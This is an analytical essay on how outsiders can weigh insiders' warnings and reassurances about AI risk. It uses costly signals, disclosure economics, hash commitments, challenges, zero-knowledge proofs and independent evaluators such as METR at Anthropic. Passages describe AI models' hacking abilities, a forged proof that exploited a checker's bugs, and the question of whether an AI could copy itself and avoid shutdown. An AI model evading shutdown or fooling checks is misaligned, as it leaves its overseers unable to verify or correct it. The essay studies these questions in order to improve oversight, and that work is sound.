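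Daniel Kokotajlo made the clearest sacrifice of the three when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing staff. It forbade them to criticise the company for life, and those who refused to sign could lose all their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take vested shares from people who had refused, but he couldn't have counted on that when he made his decision.

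Coxon's loss came from leaving early, whereas Kokotajlo risked his money only to keep the right to speak. Someone with nothing critical to say would have signed the agreement. His refusal is therefore close to conclusive evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't help us judge whether his median date for automated programming is right.

A loss is evidence of a speaker's sincerity only if the speaker chose it. In the same period OpenAI parted with three alignment and safety researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information. If one of them issues a warning next year, the lost job will not show that the warning is sincere, and outsiders might have some reason to doubt it if the researcher holds a grievance.

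### What they may have gained

Resigners also gain things they could not have had by staying. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, which few researchers four months into a job can expect. Robinson got space in a national magazine and then a radio interview (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Kokotajlo became one of the best-known forecasters in the field. None of them could have been sure of this beforehand, and most people who leave a company with a warning get little notice. But each famous resignation makes the next one look more promising, which gives people more reason to resign over a warning they don't believe.

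Money for work on AI safety is a less obvious reward. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Much larger sums for such work depend on two AI companies going public successfully. A safety researcher who hopes for some of that money benefits if people worry about AI, but also if the companies causing that worry are highly valued. That gives the researcher reasons both to raise alarm and to stay on good terms with the companies, so an outsider cannot assume that the funding pushes every recipient to exaggerate.

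Yoshua Bengio also has an interest of this kind. His nonprofit LawZero, which aims to build AI that is safe by design, received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In October, in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Bengio published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. If they follow his advice to leave, LawZero is one of the places that could hire them.

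In the letter, Bengio admits, against his own interest, that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning. A reader can take this as a reason to doubt his earlier reassurances, and also his present alarm, since a person who once believed what suited him could be doing it again. But the admission is more informative about researchers who still build AI and say they are not worried. Bengio was once in their position, and he reports that a sincere reassurance can come from a wish to keep working.

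If many people took Bengio's advice, insiders' statements would become harder to interpret. The employees who stayed would be less worried on average than those who left, so a company could truthfully report that its staff were calm. To interpret that report, outsiders would have to count the people who had left.

His letter also sharpens an old objection to people like Evan Hubinger, who warn of extinction and keep working at an AI company. The objection is that they would resign if they believed their own warnings. Some believers would, but others might think that the next person in the job would be less careful, or that they can do more good from the inside. Sincere and insincere people both have reasons to stay, so staying is only weak evidence of insincerity. Still, it gives outsiders less evidence of sincerity than resigning would, and the speaker still has a salary and shares to protect.

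### Warnings from companies that are about to sell shares

The charge of fear marketing is harder to dismiss when a warning comes from a company than when it comes from someone who has just left one. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic's planned share offering, and frightening descriptions of a product can also advertise it. When OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, it warned the public and also told customers that the model was very good at hacking.

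A warning that a company's system is dangerously capable flatters the product. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence does not, because it is an admission that the company does not know how to control what it is building. A marketing department might still find the statement useful as proof of the company's candour. But if such warnings were only fear marketing, an outsider would expect to hear a lot about capability and very little about incompetence.

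The timing of corporate announcements does not fit a simple marketing explanation either. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes a week in which Anthropic, then close to publishing its prospectus, loosened safeguards that had annoyed customers and promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. OpenAI, which was further from listing its shares, stressed danger. If companies raised the alarm to sell shares, Anthropic should have been the louder of the two. This was only one week, though, and Axios expects both companies to swing between caution and optimism because they have to satisfy regulators and investors at the same time.

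Companies can face lawsuits over what they write in a prospectus, but American securities law punishes them for hiding serious risks and hardly ever for listing too many. Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* reports that Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges existential risks. A statement that its products posed no such risk would have been more informative, because a company takes a greater legal risk by falsely denying a danger than by overstating one.

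Critics also point to the companies' conduct. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* notes that Anthropic released its most capable public model to date in June and did not respond when asked about the tension with its warnings. The release may be hypocritical, but Samuel Marks's explanation, that developers think they are racing less responsible rivals, could also be true. Yoder describes a similar problem in diplomacy. Governments with peaceful aims often hesitate to disarm because they would be exposed if the other side were hostile, and their hesitation makes it easier for aggressive governments to pass as peaceful. An AI company that only claimed to be afraid would keep releasing models too, so an outsider can't tell it from a sincere one by its releases.

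### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require the leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside them. Governments could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself.

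The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. If a risk assessment cost $50 million, a company with $65 billion in annual revenue would spend less than 0.1% of it on the assessment, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend half. Amodei aims the rules at leading companies, which would spare most small firms but not one trying to catch up. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days, however, would fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Competitors could use that time to close the gap, so a company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose it.

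Even so, Anthropic gives up little by making the proposal, because Congress may never pass it. Observing the waiting period on its own would be a real sacrifice. The plan would also be easier to distinguish from regulatory capture if it paid for smaller companies' assessments.

Sacks also has a position to defend. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says Sacks considers building AI data centres essential to the American economy. Someone who holds that view has reason to resist rules that might slow construction, and Sacks lost nothing by making the charge.

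In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman had backed it. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

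Whatever the court decides, the lawsuit highlights a motive for a joint slowdown that AI companies would have even if AI were harmless. Each company spends enormous sums to avoid falling behind the others. If they all slowed down, each could save money and keep its place. An outsider should therefore give less weight to a joint call for a slowdown than to one company slowing down alone.

The suit has also made such calls riskier, but the added risk does little to make them more credible, because defending a lawsuit costs an honest executive as much as a bluffer. It may also silence some honest executives. In May, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) had asked the government to say when AI companies may coordinate and share information on safety. Clear guidance would remove one excuse for not cooperating, so outsiders could infer more from a company's failure to do so.

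### Acts that would cost a company more if its warning were false

Outsiders can test a company's warning by looking for an action that would make little financial sense if the company didn't believe it. The best example is holding back a finished model. Ball explains that AI companies recover much of a model's enormous training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay loses valuable sales. Suppose a month's delay costs $1 billion in sales, and a company thinks an immediate release has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost it $20 billion. Waiting until it has fixed the problem costs the company $1 billion but avoids an expected loss of $2 billion. A company that thought the model was safe would expect to lose $1 billion by waiting and gain nothing in return.

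Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, at about the time Robinson resigned. That decision deserves more weight than anything OpenAI's executives said that month. It does not prove much about the risk of extinction, because a company can hold back a model that might help criminals without expecting it to end the world. Companies also delay products that work badly or cost too much to run, so outsiders should ask which test the model failed and what would allow its release.

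Promises to stop at some future danger point are weaker. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them, and the two obstacles it describes also apply to companies. The first is that the stakes grow. A promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain, so a $1 billion penalty that deters a company today may be trivial when the next model is worth $100 billion. The second is that the people in charge change. The executives who made the promise may leave, and after a share offering those who stay answer to new owners.

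A company's offer to accept legal liability for any harm its model does supports its assurance that the model is safe, because the company will pay more if the model is dangerous. The offer doesn't support assurances about the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them and nobody could collect after human extinction.

### Sceptics, investors and officials

The interests of people who offer reassurance are just as easy to find. LeCun left Meta to start a company that pursues a different approach to AI, and he gains if investors agree that current methods have reached their limits. Starting the company is also evidence that he is sincere, since he has staked years of work on that view. His decision is much less relevant to whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because a new approach that worked might be dangerous too.

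Marcus has built an audience by doubting what AI companies say, so he would lose standing if he changed his mind. In 2022 he also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would not match human abilities by 2029. More commentators should offer bets like this, and either side can, because someone who doesn't believe their own claim would expect to lose more money by betting on it than someone who does.

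Someone who bets that the world will end could never collect afterwards, so they have to be paid first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. With interest at 2% above inflation, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years. If p is Yudkowsky's probability that the world ends, he expects to repay $200 × (1 − p), which is less than $129 only if p is above about 35%. The terms therefore suit someone who is very worried, but $200 is too little to show much about a public figure, who might gain more than that from the publicity.

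Investors who own shares in AI companies want the public to think the technology is powerful and under control, so they benefit from warnings that advertise its power but lose from those that frighten customers or lead to strict rules. Investors in a rival company may want the rules to apply only to its competitor. An investor's opinion is more informative when they trade on it. Someone who sells most of a large holding because of the danger gives up any later profit, which they would be unlikely to do as a bluff, although investors also sell when they think a price has peaked.

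Officials also gain from both warnings and reassurance. A minister who has promised growth from AI has reason to play down the danger, and an agency that regulates AI may get a larger budget if legislators are afraid. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, gets attention from a frightened public. The Pentagon official who complained of a "doom loop" works for a department that wants to use AI. Officials are more likely to lose their jobs over a disaster they dismissed than over one they prevented, which pushes cautious officials towards warning.

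Outsiders can check whether they are being fair by imagining someone with the same interest arguing the other side. Anyone who discounts Coxon's warning because he owns OpenAI shares should also discount a reassurance from an investor who owns far more.

### Acts ranked by how hard they are to fake

The ranking below starts with the acts that would require the greatest sacrifice from a bluffer. The order is a matter of judgement, and an act can move up or down several places depending on how much the speaker gives up.

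| Act | What a bluffer would lose | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Risking vested shares to keep the right to criticise, as Kokotajlo did | Most of a family's wealth | Very little, though the speaker may be sincere and wrong |
| Holding back a finished model alone, with a stated reason | Sales in the model's most profitable months | A product that works badly or costs too much to run |
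| Letting outsiders inspect the evidence and publish what they find | The company's reputation, when they find nothing | A choice of friendly inspectors or a narrow set of questions |
| Starting a company on the strength of a view, as LeCun did | Years of work | The hope of profit, with investors bearing most of the loss |
| Resigning shortly before shares vest, as Coxon did | The shares and a salary | A wish to leave anyway, or a better offer |
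| Accepting liability for harm, in support of a reassurance | Damages, if the harm occurs | Confidence that the company could never pay for the worst cases |
| Making a large, dated public bet | The stake | Wealth that makes the stake trivial, or a desire for publicity |
| Resigning after shares have vested | A salary | Retirement, exhaustion or a grievance |
| Making a specific claim that an opponent could refute | Credibility, if the opponent replies | An honest mistake |
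| Proposing a law that would also bind the speaker | Little, unless the law passes | Rules that would hurt rivals more |
| Signing a letter that one's employer supports | Almost nothing | Loyalty, or pressure from colleagues |
| Giving a p(doom), or declaring that there is no danger, in an interview | Nothing | Almost anything |

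## Reading withheld evidence and proving a finding without publishing it

Speakers who give up a fortune show that they believe their warning, but they may still say that the evidence has to stay secret. Sometimes it does, but someone with no evidence would say the same thing. Outsiders therefore need a way to judge a refusal to share evidence, and speakers with a real finding need a way to prove it safely.

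### What silence shows

Economists first studied this problem in markets. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers of good products reveal their quality even when no law requires it. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100, every seller can prove the true figure for free, and nobody can fake a proof. Buyers who hear nothing assume the average, 50, so every seller above 50 shows proof. Buyers then know that silent sellers are below 50 and assume 25, so every seller above 25 shows proof too. This "unravelling" continues until only the worst seller has any reason to keep quiet. If evidence about AI worked this way, an outsider could assume that anyone who showed no evidence had none.

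Buyers can rarely assume that a silent seller has the worst goods. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that some sellers stay silent because disclosure is costly. If goods are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 and proof costs 10, sellers whose goods are worth less than 20 do better to stay silent. If proof costs 30, so does everyone below 60. Ronald Dye added in 1985 that buyers may not know whether a seller has any proof. If proof is free but half the sellers have none, buyers will value a silent seller's goods at about 41, and sellers who could prove only a lower value can hide among those with no proof. Both complications apply to AI, where some evidence is hazardous to publish and some is an insider's tacit judgement.

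A likelihood ratio shows how much the silence should count:

ratio for silence = P(no evidence shown, if the claim is true) ÷ P(no evidence shown, if it is false)

Suppose nobody can document a false claim, and everyone who can safely document a true one does so. If speakers can safely document true claims of this kind 90% of the time, silence is 0.1 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, and an outsider who started at 50% should lower the claim's probability to about 9%. If they can do so only 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 and the probability should fall only to 44%. But people also keep quiet out of habit or on a lawyer's advice. If only half of those who could safely document a true claim did so, the ratio of 0.1 would rise to 0.55.

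Usually only some of the evidence is dangerous to publish. A company that says its model could help a novice make a biological weapon can't publish the recipe, but it can say how many novices it tested, what they had to do and who marked the results. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from the missing recipe, but if the company won't say how many novices it tested, that is a strong reason to doubt its claim. They should ask which part of the evidence is dangerous and expect to see the rest.

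People who offer reassurance usually have less excuse for withholding evidence than people who give warnings. A company may want to keep its test questions private so that they stay useful, but revealing that a model passed a safety test doesn't help attackers. If a company calls its model safe and doesn't publish the scores, the ratio is probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.8.

### Two models that companies withheld

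In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a much smaller version and some samples, so outsiders could see that the writing was unusually fluent for its time, but they could not test the full model.

That August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 could do roughly what OpenAI had said, but the harm OpenAI feared did not visibly follow. The delay was a precaution rather than a failed forecast, but sceptics still have good reason to mention GPT-2 when a company calls a model too dangerous to release.

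Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It produced working attacks on one set of Firefox flaws 181 times, while an earlier model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws, but software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of them, so it withheld the details of nearly all the others. It gave the model to partners including Apple, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026) so that they could repair their software first.

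*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, complained that the model's 244-page safety document contained no count of unknown flaws, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false alarms. These are reasonable requests, since a count doesn't help a hacker. Carlini and colleagues had already answered part of the complaint in their launch post, which said that contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic hired the contractors and sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the same rate may not hold for the thousands they had not seen.

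Better evidence soon came from outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

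Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that most bug reports written by AI had been worthless a few months earlier, so Mozilla had reason to be sceptical. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude with only three entries, so many of the 271 were probably minor. Mozilla also thought that an elite human researcher could have found every one.

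So outsiders soon had good evidence that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking, though perhaps not for every detail of Anthropic's description. They had no comparable evidence that releasing it would have caused a disaster. The evidence on GPT-2 also supported the claim about its abilities without settling whether it would cause harm.

### Dated commitments

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that readers could not verify much of what they wrote, and they used an old idea to make themselves accountable. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, which let him prove two years later that he had already known it. The modern version uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the file can compute the string, but there is no known practical way to recover the file from the string or to find a second file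 that produces the same one. The procedure is as follows:

1. The speaker writes the document and adds a long random number, so that nobody can discover the contents by hashing likely guesses.
2. The speaker publishes the hash somewhere that records the date.
3. Once it is safe, the speaker publishes the document and the random number.
4. Anyone can hash them and check that the result matches.

Carlini and colleagues published hashes for several unfixed flaws, including one in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart. They promised to reveal the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for fixing it. For a flaw reported on the day of the post, the deadline was 20 August 2026.

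Until the document is published, a hash adds nothing to the speaker's word, because the hash of a blank page would look no different. Even after publication, the hash proves only that the document existed by the date the hash was published, and the document may still be wrong. A dishonest speaker can also publish hashes of ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Speakers should therefore say how many hashes they have published and promise to release all the documents by a fixed date. If a speaker misses that deadline, outsiders can assume there is very little excuse for the silence.

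An employee who sees something alarming could use the same method by writing an account that evening and publishing its hash. Years later, the employee could use the hash to show that the account had not been changed to fit what happened since.

### Challenges set by someone else

A claimant can also prove an ability by using it on a problem that someone else has chosen. In 1535 the mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia, who had a secret method for solving cubic equations, solved all 30 problems that a rival set him and kept the method to himself. A modern challenge works in much the same way:

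1. Someone independent creates a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a message encrypted with a random key.
2. The claimant returns the answer without explaining the method.
3. The setter checks it and publishes the result, including the number of attempts.

The AI Security Institute's hacking tasks follow this pattern. The institute hides a piece of text inside a computer system, and a model that returns the text has almost certainly broken in.

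The cryptographer Matthew Green explains on his blog Cryptography Engineering why proving a finding without publishing it suits some results and not others. His examples are two attacks found by Mythos Preview and published by Anthropic in July 2026. One was on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents that had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers had published a weakened version as a challenge, and the attack code breaks it within hours. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key.

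The other attack was on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that scrambles data in 7 rounds instead of the full cipher's 10 or more. Anthropic says the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. A machine that encrypted a billion billion messages a second would need more than a million years to encrypt that many. Since nobody can run the attack, the only way to check it is to follow the argument on paper. Mythos Preview took a week to find the attack, and two of Anthropic's researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green still wasn't sure how much of the improvement was real.

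Anthropic published both attacks in full, so secrecy doesn't explain the difference. An outsider who isn't a cryptographer can't check the AES result even with the full paper. But Anthropic could have proved the HAWK result without publishing anything, by asking HAWK's designers for a new weakened key and sending back the answer. The same test may work for the encryption weaknesses that AI companies withheld in December 2026, if the attacks can actually be run.

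Computers can sometimes check a written argument if someone turns it into a formal proof. Green warns that an expert must still confirm that the theorem proved is the one people care about.

Challenges are often easier than the real task, as HAWK's weakened version and the institute's undefended network were. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds once in 20 tries on average will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100. Failure proves little, since a newer version of the model may soon succeed. In April Mythos Preview could not complete the institute's second simulated network, but *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version did so in May, in 3 of 10 attempts.

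### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend tells him they are different colours. To test this, the man puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend would have to guess and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the man can be almost certain that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

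In March 2026 Google used such a proof to support a warning. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, web traffic and much else. A large enough quantum computer could break it. No such machine exists, but the more efficient the attack, the smaller the machine it would need. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced that Google had designed an attack that would take a few minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), about a twentieth of the previous estimate.

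Google had published its earlier attacks in full. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) explain that this time they thought the details might help criminals or hostile states. But if they said nothing, owners of cryptocurrency might think they had plenty of time to switch to safer methods. An estimate without evidence could also cause a panic, which might damage a currency as badly as an attack.

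An attack would spend most of its effort repeating one calculation, called point addition, 28 times. Google proved only that it had a circuit (a sequence of quantum operations) that does this calculation within certain limits. One version of the circuit uses at most 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected units, each made of many physical ones) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. Each repetition also needs about 0.2 million gates to look up numbers in a table, so the whole attack takes about 28 × 2.9 million, or 81 million, gates. Google rounded this up to a limit of 90 million.

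The proof worked like this:

1. Google wrote a checking program and published it, but kept the circuit secret.
2. The program computed a hash of the circuit, which committed Google to that exact design.
3. It used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test problems, so Google could not pick easy ones.
4. It simulated the circuit on every problem, counted the qubits and gates, and stopped if an answer was wrong or a count exceeded its limit.
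5. Special software produced a short certificate that the program had run to the end, which anyone could check without seeing the circuit.

Occasional failures are acceptable, because a circuit that gave wrong answers on 1% of inputs would spoil at most 1% of attacks. A circuit that failed more often would have at most a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance of passing all 9,024 tests, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. The chance has to be this small because a cheat could alter the circuit slightly, get a new set of test problems and try again billions of times.

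### How Trail of Bits proved something false

About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a certificate for an even better circuit, which used 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. No real circuit could do this calculation without Toffoli gates, but Google's software accepted the certificate as genuine.

The mathematics was sound, but the checking program had bugs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the program did not check whether each instruction in the secret circuit was valid. Keegan Ryan, who found the flaws, wrote invalid instructions that made the program carry out Toffoli gates without counting them. The forged circuit actually used about 6 million of these gates. The program also let an instruction use the same qubit as both input and output, which allowed Ryan to erase information in a way no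 quantum computer can.

Google corrected the program and published new proofs for the same circuits. Trail of Bits agreed that Google's scientific claims were unaffected.

For those two weeks, the figure of 1 in 2¹³⁰ was a poor guide to how much to trust the certificate. If an outsider thought a dishonest company would have had a 1 in 50 chance of finding and using such a bug, the certificate's likelihood ratio was 50, which is still strong evidence but far below 2¹³⁰. The faulty proof also gave better protection against honest mistakes than against fraud, since nobody would write Ryan's invalid instructions by accident. Trail of Bits concludes that such proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, software and the people who check them rather than in scientists.

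Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the checking program with clear instructions. An outsider who can't read code should therefore ask whether the claimant has published the checker, how long it has been public, and whether anyone with a reason to break it has tried.

### How long the method stayed secret

On 1 June, two months after the announcement, a French researcher published circuits that nearly matched Google's. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, describes a design with about 1.5% more qubits but fewer Toffoli gates, and supplies the code so that others can test it. (Manon Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, writes that the secret lasted only a few days, but this was the first design to match Google's.)

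Craig Gidney, who found the improvements that Google hid, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that his team never expected the secret to last the year, because Google had published the key technique four months earlier in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. He expects similar attempts at secrecy to fail too, because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He also warns that the announcement tells criminals whom to threaten, and he concludes that researchers should simply publish.

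Later events support his first point. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved circuits for the same calculation. Entries were scored by multiplying qubits by gates, with lower scores being better. By late July the best score was less than half that of Google's circuit, although the contest set a slightly easier task. A version adapted for use in a real attack still needed fewer qubits and fewer gates than Google's.

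| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million in fact |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted version | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

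Gidney calls the proof's benefits negligible, which seems a little harsh. For two months, the proof gave people who run vulnerable systems a better reason to believe Google than its reputation alone, and the open circuits then showed that the claim was realistic. But it failed to keep the method from attackers. Anyone who hopes to hide a more dangerous discovery this way should expect the announcement to start a race to repeat it.

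### Why these methods can't prove a forecast of catastrophe

Google's proof covered only part of its warning. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits assumes error rates and control speeds that nobody has achieved in a machine of that size, and any date for building one is a forecast. Bischoff says Google found that quantum computers could crack common encryption by the end of the decade, which adds a date that the proof didn't cover. Even Gidney, who knew the secret circuits as well as anyone, could only roughly judge the timing. He put the chance of a machine able to break this encryption existing within years at more than 10% but not more than 50%.

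An even larger part of a warning about human extinction cannot be proved. Challenges and zero-knowledge proofs work only for statements that someone can check now, such as "this circuit gives the right answer" or "this model can break into that network". No program can take Evan Hubinger's reasons as input and confirm that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%. He could publish a hash of a private forecast, but revealing the forecast later would show only when he made it.

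These methods can still settle a factual question behind the disagreement, such as whether an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. A company with such a system could demonstrate these abilities on a sealed network that someone else had built. Even then, the sceptics in the 2023 study expected to remain far less worried than the other side.

The methods also support alarms better than reassurances, because one test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but no number of tests can prove that it isn't. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million uses. It would have a 99% chance of passing 9,024 random tests, yet a billion uses would produce about 1,000 disasters. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately and keep trying until one works. Even if a company published a flawless zero-knowledge proof that its model had passed every test, an outsider would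 still need to know who chose the tests and how hard they had tried to make the model fail.

Much of what insiders say they have seen can't be proved mathematically. If an employee says that managers ignored a memo, a hash can show that the memo existed, but someone still has to read it, ask what the managers knew and decide whether the complaint was fair. When the memo is confidential, that person has to be a reviewer whom both the company and the public trust.

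## Letting trusted reviewers see the evidence

A reviewer who has read a confidential memo can tell outsiders what it shows, but they then have to take the reviewer's word for it. That still helps, because outsiders can find out a good deal about a reviewer. Few people outside Anthropic can check how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but anyone can ask who picked the people who looked into it and whether they were free to publish what they found. A short checklist covers most of what matters:

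1. Who chose the reviewers, who pays them, and who can end the arrangement? Reviewers who need a company's goodwill to keep working have a reason to be gentle.
2. What may they see, and whom may they question? If the company selects the documents, reviewers can vouch only for that selection.
3. Who decided what they should investigate? A company can get a good verdict by asking about something it does well.
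4. Who can edit or delay the report? Cutting real secrets is reasonable, but someone has to decide what counts as one.
5. May they publish an unwelcome verdict, and may they say what the company removed? It is reassuring if they have already done both.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR may publish what it finds and that Anthropic cannot veto it. Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls within them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models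 About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment for its main assessment that autumn but had free use of Anthropic's models.

For that assessment, a small METR team studied internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

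The finding supports one part of the insiders' warnings. Evan Hubinger worries about AI that improves itself, and METR found that AI is probably already speeding up the work of improving AI. The finding doesn't show that the resulting systems would harm anyone.

Anthropic said that it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report because the details could help other developers move faster. But METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with four companies, stated that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell which report requires more trust.

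Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions. The company's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December, declining to give the committee the unredacted report and accepting that this makes METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). The refusal is only weak evidence against the finding, since rivals could use the redacted details. But Anthropic's statement that it broadly agrees with METR adds little support, because a company about to sell shares has no reason to dispute a report that its research has doubled in speed.

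METR has already published unfavorable findings about Anthropic. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but judged that the report's evidence did not establish this. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its own early warning threshold.

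That later review also depended on seeing a private document. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's public report in August said AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could tell how much doubt it left out.

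In both reviews, however, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. Nobody knows what would happen if METR judged the risk high and Anthropic disagreed. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

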